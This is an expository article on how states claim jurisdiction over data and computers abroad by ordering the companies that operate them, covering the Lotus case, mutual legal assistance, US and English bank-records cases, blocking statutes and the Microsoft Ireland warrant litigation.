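# Jurisdiction over data and computing through control of the operator

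## How a state gains power over data and machines abroad

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, property and events. It has mostly been based on territory, so a government controls what is inside its borders and asks other governments for help with what is outside. Computer networks weakened that link, because a company can run machines in one country from a desk in another. A state with power over the company can therefore order it to hand over data held abroad or change what machines there do. The *operator* is the company that runs a service or data center and can issue commands to its machines, whether or not it owns the building. Its *home state* is where the operator or its parent company has its headquarters or legal seat. The *host state* is where the hardware is located.

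An email company in Seattle may store a customer's mailbox on a server in Dublin. When an employee in Seattle types a command, the server checks the employee's credentials, reads the message from its disk and sends a copy to Seattle, all within a second or so. Nobody in Ireland has to do anything, and the server would respond the same way to an employee in Dublin. Microsoft was in this position when its dispute with US prosecutors began in 2013. According to *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*, a Congressional Research Service analysis for the US Congress, the company did not deny that it could reach emails in Dublin from computers inside the United States.

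If a prosecutor in Seattle wants a copy of a customer's message stored in Ireland, the United States and Ireland can each claim that its law governs the copying, and perhaps so can the country where the customer lives. The strength of each claim depends on the kind of power the state intends to use.

### Making rules, judging and enforcing

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to particular persons or things, mainly through courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance, for instance by searching a building or seizing a disk. Ryngaert (2021) notes in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* that the division matters because different rules limit each power.

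In the Seattle case, the US Congress can pass a statute about emails that American companies hold anywhere, the Irish parliament can pass one about data on Irish soil, and both statutes can be valid at the same time. A judge in Seattle can hear a case about the Dublin mailbox, but an FBI agent cannot go into the Dublin data center and take the server. According to the International Law Commission (2006), the United Nations body that works on codifying international law, a state may perform enforcement functions on another state's territory only with that state's consent. The Dutch government, for example, agreed to let a Scottish court sit in the Netherlands to try the suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing. Where states have instead sent agents abroad to abduct suspects, the usual complaint has been that they breached the other state's sovereignty.

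Enforcement is the most territorial of the three powers because two police forces cannot both have final authority in the same building, whereas a foreign statute has little effect on the host state until somebody acts on it. A state cannot lawfully enforce a rule that it had no authority to make, but it can make a rule or decide a case without being able to enforce the result abroad. Some national courts have taken cases despite this limit, including the French court that ruled against the American company Yahoo! over content on its website.

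### The Lotus rule

The classic authority on these limits is the judgment in the *Lotus* case. On August 2, 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, which sank, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore to give evidence, and then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France objected that Turkey could not try a Frenchman for something he did aboard a French ship unless it could point to a rule of international law that allowed it.

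The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, sided with Turkey in 1927. It reasoned that a state may not exercise its power "in any form" on another state's territory unless a rule from custom or treaty allows it. Inside its own territory, however, a state has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws and courts to things that happened elsewhere, and needs no special permission to do so. The judges gave an example that fits digital evidence well. If a warship at the scene of a collision sent an officer aboard the foreign vessel to take evidence, that would "undoubtedly" break international law. But Turkey could try Demons at home for what he had done aboard the *Lotus*.

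A company with an office in Seattle is within the court's reach, like a ship in harbor. The court can reach the people who hold the evidence without sending anyone to where the evidence is. Whether that respects the first half of the Lotus rule is the central disagreement in this subject. The home state can argue that it acts only at home: its judge sits in Seattle, any fine comes out of an American bank account, and the employee never leaves the room. The host state can answer that the court has still taken something out of Ireland, through the company, and that the rule's phrase "in any form" covers this. The Lotus judgment doesn't settle the question, because in 1927 nobody could search a ship without boarding it. By its logic, the home state has the stronger argument when the order only requires people at home to hand something over, but that argument is weaker when the order changes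 what happens in the host state.

### Territory and nationality

The freedom that the Court described has since narrowed. On the modern view, which Ryngaert discusses, a state needs a "genuine connection" with a matter to make rules about it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential summary of the law by a private body of jurists, includes the two most common connections, territory and nationality. A state may regulate conduct that takes place at least in substantial part on its territory, things present there, and conduct abroad that has or is meant to have a substantial effect there. It may also regulate the activities of its nationals "outside as well as within its territory", and the International Law Commission counts corporations, ships and aircraft among the nationals covered.

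The United States can invoke both grounds in the example, because the company is American and the employee typed the command in Seattle. Ireland can invoke territory, because the server is there. Not every link to a state is strong enough to justify jurisdiction. Ryngaert doubts, for instance, that a foreign payment has a genuine connection with the United States merely because it clears in dollars through an American bank.

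No settled rule ranks one state's valid claim above another's. The 1987 *Restatement (Third)* treated weighing the states' interests as a duty under international law, but its 2018 successor treats it only as a principle that US courts use to interpret US statutes. Ryngaert agrees that too few states followed the practice to make it binding custom, but argues that general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality may still require some weighing. In daily practice, courts still apply comity, which means they consider another state's laws and interests before enforcing their own orders. An operator can therefore face valid but contradictory orders from two states and have to choose which law to break.

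### Reaching the company

A state also needs personal jurisdiction over the particular company. This is a court's power over a person or firm because of its presence in, or ties to, the court's territory. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) describes how American courts decide whether they have it. The easiest case is a company present in the United States. For a company based abroad that serves American customers, judges examine the nature, quantity and quality of its contacts with the country. In civil cases about websites, they have looked at how interactive the site was, whether the company promoted it to local customers, and how many of them used it. The more deliberately a company aimed its business at the United States, the more likely a court is to find jurisdiction. The paper defends American practice, but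 here it describes a limit that the Constitution places on US power. It adds that some other countries claim more jurisdiction than US law allows.

Multinational companies complicate this because what people call one company is often dozens of legally separate companies. A branch is an office of the same legal person, so if the Seattle firm runs its Dublin site as a branch, a court with power over the firm can order it to fetch whatever the branch holds. A subsidiary is a separate company wholly or mostly owned by a parent, usually with its own directors and the nationality of the country where it was formed. An order to the parent does not automatically bind the subsidiary, but the parent can often get what the court wants by instructing the subsidiary's directors or logging in to a shared system. American courts ask whether the company before them has possession, custody, or control of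 the material, which depends on what the company can obtain rather than where the material is.

It is harder for a court to obtain a parent company's data through a subsidiary than a subsidiary's data through the parent. If the court has power over only the Irish subsidiary, and the subsidiary's staff have no credentials for servers in Seattle, an order against it may produce no data.

Governments have long disagreed over how far a state may regulate foreign subsidiaries on the basis of their parent company's nationality. When the United States extended its export controls in June 1982, the European Community protested that the measures sought to regulate non-American companies' conduct outside the United States. Yet the Community also used the local subsidiaries of multinational corporations to establish jurisdiction over the corporations' activities, according to the International Law Commission.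 A state that orders a parent company to use its own powers over a subsidiary relies on the parent's nationality. This is easier to defend than legislating directly for the foreign subsidiary, which treats it as a national of a state where it was never incorporated.

### Where cloud data sits

Control of the operator matters more because data, unlike most paper files, has no fixed and meaningful location. A cloud provider decides where to put data for engineering and commercial reasons. It places a mailbox near its user so that it loads quickly, keeps copies in other buildings in case one fails, and may split a large file across several machines. According to the Congressional Research Service, Microsoft mostly stored email in the data center closest to where users said they were from when they signed up. A customer who named the wrong country could therefore have their email stored outside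 the country where they lived.

The U.S. Department of Justice describes the networks of some of the largest providers as having data "in near-constant transit", moving automatically between servers and across borders. Sometimes the provider does not know where a given item is, and data may leave a country soon after an official has asked that country for it. The Department wanted orders that apply regardless of location, so it had an interest in presenting location as meaningless, and its description does not fit every service. Many business customers pay to store their data in a region they choose, often with the local law in mind, and the provider's contract commits it to keep the data there.

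Unlike data, a server hall cannot be moved across a border overnight, although an operator with spare capacity elsewhere can move its work. The host state knows where the building is and can send police to it. The operator's home state has power over the machines inside only as long as they accept the operator's commands.

### Asking the other state for help

A state that needs evidence from another country traditionally asks that country to collect it, usually under a treaty. This procedure, called mutual legal assistance, respects the other country's authority over its own territory. The United States' first bilateral treaty of this kind, with Switzerland, took effect in 1977.

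Suppose a prosecutor in Lyon is investigating a fraud between two French residents, and the suspect uses an American email service. The prosecutor sends a request to the French justice ministry, which forwards it to the Office of International Affairs in the U.S. Department of Justice. Lawyers there check it against American standards. For the contents of an email, this generally means probable cause, or sworn facts that make it likely the account contains evidence of a crime. If the request falls short, they need more information from Lyon. If it passes, they or a federal prosecutor's office apply to an American judge for a warrant and serve it on the company. The company gives the data to the American authorities, who forward it to France. The United States thus keeps control of each step taken on its territory, as the Lotus rule requires.

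Mutual legal assistance is slow. In 2013 a review group appointed by the US president found that requests to the United States took about ten months on average, a figure that the Center for Democracy & Technology (2015) and the R Street Institute (2018) cite in arguing for reform. A Council of Europe committee that assessed the system in 2013 and 2014 found response times of six to 24 months, according to *Cybercrime and Mutual Legal Assistance*, a summary by the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis. Delay is still a common complaint. In Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), a survey covering 2024, 73% of responding judicial authorities in the European Union named the length of the procedure among their three main problems with countries outside the Union, compared with 38% for requests to other member states.

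Underfunding caused part of these delays, though governments that prefer direct orders to companies cite them as proof that the treaty route cannot work for digital evidence. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Criminal Division’s Process for Incoming Mutual Legal Assistance Requests* (2021) reports that foreign requests for computer records rose tenfold between 2000 and 2012, and that by 2013 each lawyer in the Office of International Affairs had an average of 264 cases. Congress did not grant that office's request for permanent extra money until the 2019 fiscal year. A new case-tracking system cost $3.57 million and never went into full use. More staff would have shortened the queue, but would not have helped when the data had already left the country that received the request.

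In the Lyon example, France turns to the United States because the email company is American, although the message itself may be on a disk in Dublin or even in France. The U.S. Department of Justice says that in many of the requests the United States receives, the provider is the investigation's only connection with the country. Lawyers built the treaty system around territory, but countries had begun to use it to send requests to the operator's home country, wherever the data was stored.

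### Orders to disclose and orders to act

A government can give an operator two kinds of order. A disclosure order requires the operator to hand over information. Its standard form is the production order, a legal demand for stored data. A conduct order requires the operator to do something else or to stop doing something, such as to delete a file, close an account, refuse a customer or switch off a service. Both kinds of order can be carried out with much the same technical access. An engineer in Seattle with full administrative access can use the same credentials to copy the Dublin mailbox, erase it or shut down the server that holds it.

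Disclosure orders and shutdown orders have very different effects in the host state. After a disclosure, the original message is still in Dublin and the customer's service runs as before. The harm, if there is any, is to the customer's privacy and to Ireland's authority over who may read data stored there. After a shutdown order, an Irish hospital or bank that relied on the service may be unable to work, even though no foreign official has entered the country. However, the operator can usually restore a suspended service, whereas it cannot make disclosed information secret again.

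The legal basis for the two types of order also differs. A state may in principle regulate what its nationals do abroad, so nationality can support either type, but a court or ministry still needs a domestic law that authorizes the particular demand. The US Stored Communications Act, the main American statute on access to stored messages, requires providers to "preserve, backup, or disclose" data. The duty to preserve is a small conduct order, since it stops the operator from deleting data on a foreign disk. But none of these duties would let a prosecutor order the Dublin server switched off. The government would need authority from another body of law, such as export controls or sanctions.

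## Orders for bank and business records kept abroad, 1960s to 2013

American courts ordered companies to produce records from their foreign offices long before email moved to data centers. They usually did this through grand jury subpoenas. A grand jury is a panel of 16 to 23 people who decide whether to charge someone with a crime, and its subpoena orders a witness to testify or to produce documents. Prosecutors need probable cause for a search warrant but not for a subpoena, as Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire explain in *Defining the Scope of “Possession, Custody, or Control” for Privacy Issues* (2020). For a subpoena, it is enough that the documents might reasonably be relevant. If the recipient refuses to comply, a judge can hold it in contempt and fine it daily until it does.

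### Citibank's records in Frankfurt

In *First National City Bank of New York v. Internal Revenue Service* (1959), the bank now called Citibank argued that records at its Panama branch were not in its possession, custody, or control. It lost in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. By the time of the same court's *United States of America v. First National City Bank* (1968), the bank no longer disputed that its head office controlled a foreign branch's papers.

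The 1968 case began when a grand jury in an antitrust investigation ordered Citibank to produce records from New York and Frankfurt on two customers, the German company Boehringer and a New York corporation with a similar name. Citibank handed over the New York records but refused even to check what records it had in Frankfurt. William Loveland, the vice-president responsible, told the grand jury that disclosure would expose the bank to civil liability in Germany.

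German bank secrecy was a duty implied in the contract between bank and customer, not a statutory one, and the customer could waive it. A bank that broke it risked a lawsuit but not prosecution. Boehringer could have asked a German court for an injunction, which would have made a breach subject to criminal penalties, but it chose not to. Instead, it told Citibank that the bank would have to "suffer the consequences" if it obeyed. The trial judge fined Citibank $2,000 a day and sentenced Loveland to 60 days in jail, with both penalties to end as soon as the bank complied.

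The Second Circuit upheld the order. It had no doubt that it had the power to do so and considered only when to use that power. It applied the American Law Institute's 1965 *Restatement (Second)*, under which courts weigh each state's vital interests, the hardship that conflicting demands would cause the person, where the required conduct would take place, the person's nationality, and whether enforcement was likely to work. The American interest was in enforcing antitrust law. The German interest looked weaker, because German law let doctors and lawyers refuse to testify in criminal cases but gave bankers no such right. The judges saw no reason to give Citibank more protection in New York than it would have had in Frankfurt. Neither government had objected to the subpoena, and the bank's contract with Boehringer excluded liability for losses caused by the acts of authorities "at home or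 abroad".

In the 1968 Citibank case, prosecutors wanted a simpler rule, under which only the threat of criminal punishment abroad could excuse a refusal to produce records. The Second Circuit rejected this. In its 1962 *Chase Manhattan Bank* decision, the court had let a bank withhold Panamanian records because disclosure was an offense in Panama, although the maximum fine was only about $100. The bank still had to help if the US government asked Panama for permission. In 1968 the court noted that losing a German banking license would hurt Citibank far more than a $100 fine, even though the loss was not a criminal penalty.

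### Marc Rich and the control test

Unlike Citibank, an American company with its head office in the court's district, Marc Rich & Co. A.G. was a Swiss commodities trader based in Zug. It had forty branch offices in thirty countries and none in the United States, but it had a wholly owned subsidiary in New York. Prosecutors suspected that the parent and subsidiary had shifted at least $20 million of the subsidiary's taxable income to the parent in 1980. In April 1982 they served the subsidiary with a subpoena addressed to the parent, for the parent's records of crude oil deals.

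The company argued that the court had no power over it and that Swiss law prohibited disclosure. The trial judge rejected both arguments and imposed a fine of $50,000 a day. The appeal, *Marc Rich & Co., A.G. v. United States of America* (1983), mainly concerned personal jurisdiction, so the Second Circuit said little about Swiss secrecy. The court dealt briefly with documents held abroad, stating that the test was "control, not location".

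The court based its power over the Swiss parent on the suspected tax evasion, which would have harmed the United States, on the New York subsidiary's alleged part in it, and on the U.S. residence of two of the parent's five directors. It did not hold that owning the subsidiary was enough. Prosecutors only had to show a reasonable probability that they could eventually prove jurisdiction. Their evidence included the subsidiary's purchase of $345 million of crude oil from its parent in 1980 and its gross loss of more than $110 million on sales to American customers. A foreign parent with no suspected role in a crime would have had a better defense. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 279 Subpoenas* lists a 1987 decision in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., also required sufficient contacts with the United States.

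### Bank secrecy in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands

The Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with branches in dozens of countries, was only a witness, unlike Marc Rich, which was itself under investigation. Prosecutors in Florida wanted the bank's records because they were investigating its customers for tax and drug offenses, and this time the obstacles were secrecy statutes.

In September 1981 a grand jury served a subpoena on the bank's Miami agency for an American customer's records held in Nassau. Under Bahamian law, an employee who disclosed them without the customer's consent or a Bahamian court's order faced a fine of up to $15,000 and two years in prison. The bank argued that it was unfair to make a "mere stakeholder" commit a crime. In *In Re Grand Jury Proceedings* (1982), the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Florida, assumed that the Bahamas might prosecute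 the bank and enforced the subpoena anyway. The judges reasoned that a company that chooses to do business in the United States accepts the burdens of US law. The Bahamian law also did not guarantee privacy, since Bahamian courts could order disclosure. The bank had suggested that prosecutors apply to a Bahamian court, but that court could not help with conduct that was a crime only under US tax law.

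The bank had also argued that the documents were in the Bahamas. The court answered that the bank would disclose them in the United States, before the grand jury. This was the weakest part of the court's reasoning, since someone in Nassau first had to find the papers and send them.

A second subpoena followed in March 1983, for the records of two people and three companies in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands. Cayman law required a bank to ask the local Grand Court for directions before giving confidential information as evidence anywhere. The bank asked, and the Grand Court ordered it not to comply. The Florida judge fined the bank $25,000 a day. By January 25, 1984, when the bank delivered the last documents, the fine had reached $1,825,000. The Eleventh Circuit upheld the full amount in *In Re Grand Jury Proceedings the Bank of Nova Scotia* (1984).

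That sum is poor evidence of how severely American courts punished companies for obeying foreign secrecy law. The Cayman governor authorized disclosure on November 17, 1983, three days after the fine began to run, and the bank produced the Cayman papers at once, when only $100,000 had built up. The rest of the fine was for Bahamian records that the Bahamian attorney general had already cleared for release but the bank had failed to find. The Eleventh Circuit called the bank "just sloppy in its search". An inspector the bank sent to Nassau found most of the records in an unlabeled box in the archives room.

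The judges addressed the Cayman law because the bank and three governments had raised it. Canada argued that the law of the place where records are kept should normally prevail. The court replied that this was not US law, and that the bank's presence in the United States was "pervasive". It also noted that American citizens already had to report foreign banking transactions, which left them with less privacy to protect.

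Prosecutors still call such orders Bank of Nova Scotia subpoenas. Congress extended the idea in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which, according to Hemmings and colleagues, lets the government demand records from a foreign bank that merely has a correspondent account in the United States, an account at an American bank through which it moves money. The demand covers records related to that account, including those kept abroad. *Obtaining Records from a Foreign Bank* recounts how a federal court in Washington used this power in 2019 against a Chinese bank with no American branches.

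### English courts decline to order production

English judges had the same kind of power over banks in London but were much more reluctant to use it. In *R v Grossman* (1981), the British tax authority sought an order against Barclays Bank in London so that it could inspect an account at a branch in the Isle of Man, which has its own laws and courts. The Court of Appeal refused because it considered the branch subject to Manx law and thought any order should therefore come from a Manx judge.

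The leading case, the Chancery Division's *Mackinnon v Donaldson, Lufkin and Jenrette Securities Corporation* (1986), put Citibank in the reverse of its 1968 position. Kenneth Mackinnon said that swindlers had taken $250,000 from him as an advance fee for a $360 million loan he never received. He had paid the money into a Bahamian company's account at Citibank in New York. The company no longer existed, so he could not get the records from it. Although Citibank was not a party to the lawsuit, he obtained an order and a subpoena against it, served at its London office, for papers at its New York head office.

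Mr Justice Hoffmann discharged both as infringements of American sovereignty. A published digest, *MacKinnon v Donaldson, Lufkin and Jenrette Securities Corporation*, sets out his reasoning. Citibank's London office gave the court personal jurisdiction over the bank, but not the right to control how a foreign company handled foreign records. Orders against banks needed particular care, because banks owe customers a duty of confidence under the law of the place where the account is kept. If every country with a branch could demand records from all the others, a bank would have to obey whichever government could put the most pressure on it. Hoffmann accepted that exceptional circumstances could justify such an order, but Mackinnon had other lawful ways to seek the evidence.

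*Mackinnon* conflicts more sharply with the Bank of Nova Scotia cases, in which American courts ordered a Canadian bank to produce Caribbean records, than with the American Citibank ruling. In the Citibank ruling of 1968, a US court gave orders to a US bank, whereas Hoffmann protected a foreign bank that was not a party to the case. *Grossman* showed more restraint than *Mackinnon*, because the English court declined to order disclosure from the foreign branch of an English bank. This restraint was still evident in 2021, when the UK Supreme Court ruled unanimously for KBR, Inc., an American company that had challenged a demand from Britain's Serious Fraud Office for documents it held outside the United Kingdom.

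### Blocking laws and the comity factors

Some states went beyond objecting to such orders and tried to stop companies from obeying them. English courts issued injunctions forbidding a bank's London branch to obey subpoenas from New York, and in *X, Y and Z v. B* (1983) the Commercial Court had to decide whether to keep them in force until trial. Other states passed blocking laws, which forbid a company to obey certain foreign orders or to send certain information abroad. A bank's customer can usually waive the protection of a secrecy law, but the customer's consent may make no difference under a blocking law, because it protects the state's own interest.

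France passed its blocking statute in 1968 to cover shipping, and greatly widened it in 1980. The amended law prohibits anyone from requesting, seeking or disclosing economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information for use as evidence in foreign proceedings, unless a treaty or other law allows it. Anyone who receives such a request must tell the responsible minister at once.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the French criminal law in *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. United States District Court* (1987). The case arose from the 1980 crash of a French-built light aircraft in Iowa, which injured the pilot and a passenger. They sued two manufacturers owned by the French state and asked for documents held in France. The companies replied that the law forbade them to answer outside the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which courts ask each other for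 evidence in civil cases.

All nine justices agreed that the treaty was not the only lawful route. Five of them also refused to require litigants to try it first. They held that a blocking statute does not remove an American court's power to order production, and matters only as evidence of a real national interest in keeping particular material secret. The French law, read literally, would have forbidden an American judge to ask a French company even simple questions. Justice Blackmun, writing for the other four, wanted courts to start with the treaty in most cases. He feared that judges would do a bad job of weighing interests case by case, and thought the executive was better placed to decide when to offend a foreign government.

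The majority left the weighing to trial judges but named five factors, taken from a draft of the *Restatement (Third)*, and conceded that other countries might not accept them. The Court published the list three years after the second Bank of Nova Scotia decision, but the dispute over the Cayman records shows how the factors apply.

| Factor | The Cayman records | Points toward |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the documents to the case | Prosecutors were tracing suspected drug money, but did not have to show why they needed these records | Unclear |
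| How specific the request is | Two named people and three named companies | Production |
| Whether the information originated in the United States | It came from a Cayman branch | Refusal |
| Other ways to obtain it | An informal 1982 arrangement let prosecutors apply through the Cayman police commissioner; it excluded tax offenses and had produced no bank records in 14 months | Production |
| Harm to each state's important interests | Drug and tax enforcement, against confidence in offshore banking, the islands' main industry | Production, in the American court's view |

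The bank would probably have lost under this list too, especially after the governor released the records. The first factor, the importance of the documents, might have helped it most, because the Eleventh Circuit had refused to make a grand jury explain why it needed them. But *Aérospatiale* was a civil case, and grand jury proceedings are secret.

Courts gave more weight to the danger of punishment abroad when they chose a penalty than when they decided whether to order production. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that a judge could not dismiss a Swiss company's lawsuit for failure to produce bank records when the company had tried in good faith and Swiss criminal law prevented it. The judge could still issue the order and impose lesser sanctions. In another 1987 case, the appeals court in Washington declined to punish a bank that was accused of no wrongdoing and had tried to comply. Because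 good faith mattered so much, Citibank and the Bank of Nova Scotia had both damaged their cases by not searching properly for records.

Prosecutors also became more careful with these subpoenas because foreign governments strongly objected to them. Where foreign law forbids disclosure, prosecutors need written approval from the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs, which considers whether the records are indispensable and whether a treaty request could obtain them instead.

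### Business records and customers' messages

By 2013 American law was fairly clear about a company's own records, but no court had settled whether the same rule covered messages that a company stored for its customers. Marc Rich's oil contracts were the company's own, but a bank's records are a harder case because the bank writes them about its customers' affairs. Hemmings and colleagues see the Bank of Nova Scotia as similar to an email provider, since both hold information about other people who are the real targets. The comparison is imperfect because a bank is a party to the transactions it records, while an email provider takes no part in the conversations it stores. In 2016 the Second Circuit observed that it had never upheld a subpoena for an item overseas when the recipient was "merely a caretaker" and somebody else had a privacy interest in it (Tobin and Denvil, 2016, *Second Circuit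 Holds That U.S. Cannot Compel By Warrant Microsoft’s Production*).

Email also removed one of the host state's better arguments, that complying with the order required someone to act on its territory. The Bank of Nova Scotia had to send a man to Nassau to open boxes, but an email company could retrieve a message stored in Dublin from the United States. But US law often required a warrant for the contents of email, and a warrant traditionally lets officers search a particular place. When prosecutors cited the bank cases against Microsoft, they were asking judges to extend a rule made for subpoenas to cover a warrant.

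## The Microsoft Ireland warrant, 2013 to 2018

On December 4, 2013, Magistrate Judge James C. Francis IV in New York signed a warrant for the contents of one MSN email account, after federal agents showed probable cause to believe that somebody was using it for drug trafficking. They served the warrant on Microsoft at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington. It covered every message since the account began, address books, pictures, records that could identify the user, and any dealings with customer support, if these were in Microsoft's possession, custody, or control.

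Microsoft had little of this in the United States. Its system assigned accounts to Dublin based on the country the user had entered, then moved the contents there and deleted the American copies. Microsoft kept only some data about email traffic for testing, parts of the online address book, and basic details such as the user's name and country on its American servers. It gave the government what it held there but refused to fetch the messages from Dublin, where a wholly owned subsidiary ran the data center, and asked Francis to quash, or cancel, that part of the warrant.

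Most of these facts come from the Second Circuit's *Microsoft v. United States* (2016), the main appeal ruling in the case. The judges never learned the customer's nationality or real address. The dispute was over whether the Stored Communications Act of 1986 allowed the order. Nobody disputed that the messages were in Ireland, that Microsoft could retrieve them from the United States, or that the agents had probable cause.

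### The argument over the word "warrant"

The Act requires the government to show more when the data it wants is more private. A subpoena is enough for a subscriber's basic details. For other records about an account, a judge must find specific facts that make them relevant to an investigation. For the contents of messages, the government generally needs a warrant issued under the procedures in the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Those rules limit ordinary search warrants to American territory and a few other places, such as US embassies. Congress had not made clear whether the Act adopted that limit along with the procedures.

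The government argued as follows:

1. The Act lets the government require a provider to disclose messages. It does not let agents enter the provider's building and search it.
2. The order therefore works like a subpoena. Congress used the word "warrant" to require probable cause and a judge's approval.
3. A company that receives a subpoena must produce whatever it controls, wherever it keeps it, as the Second Circuit held in *Marc Rich*.
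4. Microsoft's staff could retrieve the messages without leaving their desks in the United States, and would hand them over there.
5. The order therefore applied American law inside the United States, and the location of the disk made no difference.

Microsoft reached the opposite conclusion:

1. A warrant is a permission to search a particular place, and an American warrant has no force abroad.
2. Congress chose that word for the contents of messages and used "subpoena" elsewhere in the same Act, so it meant the two to differ.
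3. The messages belonged to the customer, and Microsoft only looked after them. Cases about a company's own records did not apply.
4. A company that copies a customer's messages on the government's orders seizes them for the government. Microsoft would have to seize these in Dublin.
5. Courts presume that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and in 1986 Congress had not.

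The case therefore depended on whether the retrieval counted as an act in Redmond or in Dublin. The government had made its position harder to defend by using its standard form for physical searches, which commanded an officer to search "premises". It explained that the form was only a template, but the form described a physical search, which the government said it was not conducting.

### The rulings of 2014

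Francis sided with the government. He called the order a hybrid, because agents obtain it like a search warrant but serve it like a subpoena. He conceded that Microsoft's reading was consistent with the words of the Act, but he did not believe Congress had wanted the results. Under that reading, a criminal could put his email out of reach by naming a false country when he signed up. Prosecutors would then depend on mutual legal assistance, which was slow and did not exist with every country. Francis also placed the seizure in the United States, where agents would read the messages, and noted that nobody would have to go to Ireland.

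Chief District Judge Loretta Preska upheld his decision on July 31, 2014. Her ruling rested on a passage in the *Restatement (Third)* under which American courts may order people to produce documents from abroad. The passage was weak support, as the Second Circuit later pointed out, because it applies only where a statute or court rule authorizes the order, and the parties disputed whether this statute did.

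Preska then held Microsoft in contempt at the request of both Microsoft and the government, which wanted to make sure that the Second Circuit could hear the case. A company usually cannot appeal a refusal to quash until a court has found it in contempt. The finding was a procedural step, unlike the daily fines that earlier judges had imposed on Marc Rich and the Bank of Nova Scotia.

### The Second Circuit's two-step test

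On July 14, 2016, three judges ruled unanimously for Microsoft. Judge Susan Carney, who wrote the main opinion, applied a test that the Supreme Court had set out in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010) and restated less than a month earlier in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community*. The test is meant to stop courts from applying a statute extraterritorially (to conduct or things outside the country) when Congress did not intend it.

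A court first looks for a clear sign that Congress wanted the statute to apply abroad. If there is none, the court identifies the statute's "focus", which is the conduct it regulates or the interest it protects, and asks where the conduct relevant to that focus took place. The court may apply the statute if that conduct took place in the United States, even if other events happened abroad, but not if it took place abroad, whatever the case's other links to the United States.

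The court quickly settled whether Congress had clearly indicated that the warrant provisions applied abroad, because the government conceded that they did not. Carney added that the Act also lets state judges issue these warrants. She thought Congress was unlikely to have given state courts power over data in foreign countries without addressing conflicts with foreign law.

The government argued that the Act's focus was disclosure, which would happen in the United States, but Carney found that it was privacy. Congress had passed the Act as part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act because it feared that Americans were losing the ability to keep their personal information private. The Act first forbids outsiders to break into stored messages and providers to reveal them, and then lists the conditions on which the government can obtain them. Carney therefore read disclosure as an exception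 to a general duty of secrecy. She wrote that the government's argument would have been stronger if Congress had started from a presumption that the police could have the data.

The government could obtain some email more than 180 days old with only a subpoena, if it notified the customer. It pointed out that if subpoenas reached foreign servers and warrants did not, investigators could get these older messages from Dublin but could not get newer ones even with a warrant, which requires a stronger showing. Carney replied that no court had settled whether a subpoena could reach a customer's messages abroad, and she left that question open.

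She still had to decide where Microsoft would invade the customer's privacy. She concluded that this would happen in Dublin, where the company would access the messages as the government's agent, regardless of where the customer lived or Microsoft was based. She noted that the police and the provider may not know who a customer is or where the customer lives, but they knew where this data was. She also found it hard to dismiss Ireland's interests when an American judge was ordering a company to collect data there and import it into the United States.

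The ruling depended on this step, but Carney gave it much less support than she gave her finding about privacy. A law can protect privacy without specifying where an invasion of privacy happens. If an employee opens a mailbox on a screen in Redmond, it is at least as natural to say the intrusion happens there.

### Judge Lynch's concurrence

Judge Gerard Lynch agreed with the result but called the case "very close". He saw it as a dispute over the international reach of American law, not over privacy. The agents had met the highest standard that the Constitution normally requires for a search. On the same evidence, a judge could have let them force their way into Microsoft's headquarters and take a server.

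Lynch wrote that under Carney's rule, a customer's protection depended on where a private company found it convenient to store data. Microsoft could make the messages subject to the warrant at any time by moving them to the United States, but no warrant could reach them while they stayed in Dublin, even if they described a terrorist plot. He suggested that an invasion of privacy could equally be said to take place where the customer lives.

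Lynch wrote that the Irish government would have good reason to complain about the warrant if the account belonged to an Irish person in Ireland, where Microsoft had marketed its service to him. But if the customer was an American in the United States who had lied about his address, Lynch thought it would be "remarkably formalistic" to call the order extraterritorial. He joined the ruling against the warrant because the government had not told the court which kind of customer held the account, and nothing suggested that Congress had considered either case in 1986.

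He asked Congress to revise the Act and doubted that it should simply adopt either side's position. Congress could write different rules for customers or providers of different nationalities. It could also require more than probable cause for data abroad, or limit such orders to very serious crimes or to cases where other methods would fail. Only Congress could make such compromises, because a court could only decide whether the existing Act covered the warrant.

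### The vote on rehearing

The government asked the full Second Circuit to rehear the case. On January 24, 2017, the judges split four to four on the request, which left the ruling in place. Three of the court's eleven active judges had recused themselves. Lynch had moved to senior status and the third member of the original panel was a visiting district judge, so neither could vote.

Four judges published dissents with the order, *Microsoft Corp. v. United States* (2017). José Cabranes argued from the text of the Act. Its ban on unauthorized access exempts the provider, so Microsoft needed nobody's permission to open the messages in Dublin or bring them to Redmond. The only thing it needed a warrant to do was give them to the government, and it would do that in the United States. Cabranes concluded that even if the focus was privacy, the relevant conduct was disclosure.

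Reena Raggi argued that Carney had confused two reasons for limiting American warrants. They stop at the border out of respect for other states' sovereignty, and they require probable cause to protect privacy. She also warned that if the Act did not cover data in Dublin, as the panel reasoned, its ban on voluntary disclosure might not cover it either, and a provider could escape both rules by moving customers' data abroad. Carney answered that the privacy laws of the server's country might offer some protection, but agreed that the risk was another reason for Congress to rewrite the Act.

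Dennis Jacobs thought it pointless to try to locate the data. If he could read his email on his phone, he wrote, then in an important sense the email was in his pocket. He thought a warrant should reach whatever its recipient could deliver. But he wanted Congress to consider whether other governments might make the same claim on data in the United States through American companies' offices in their countries.

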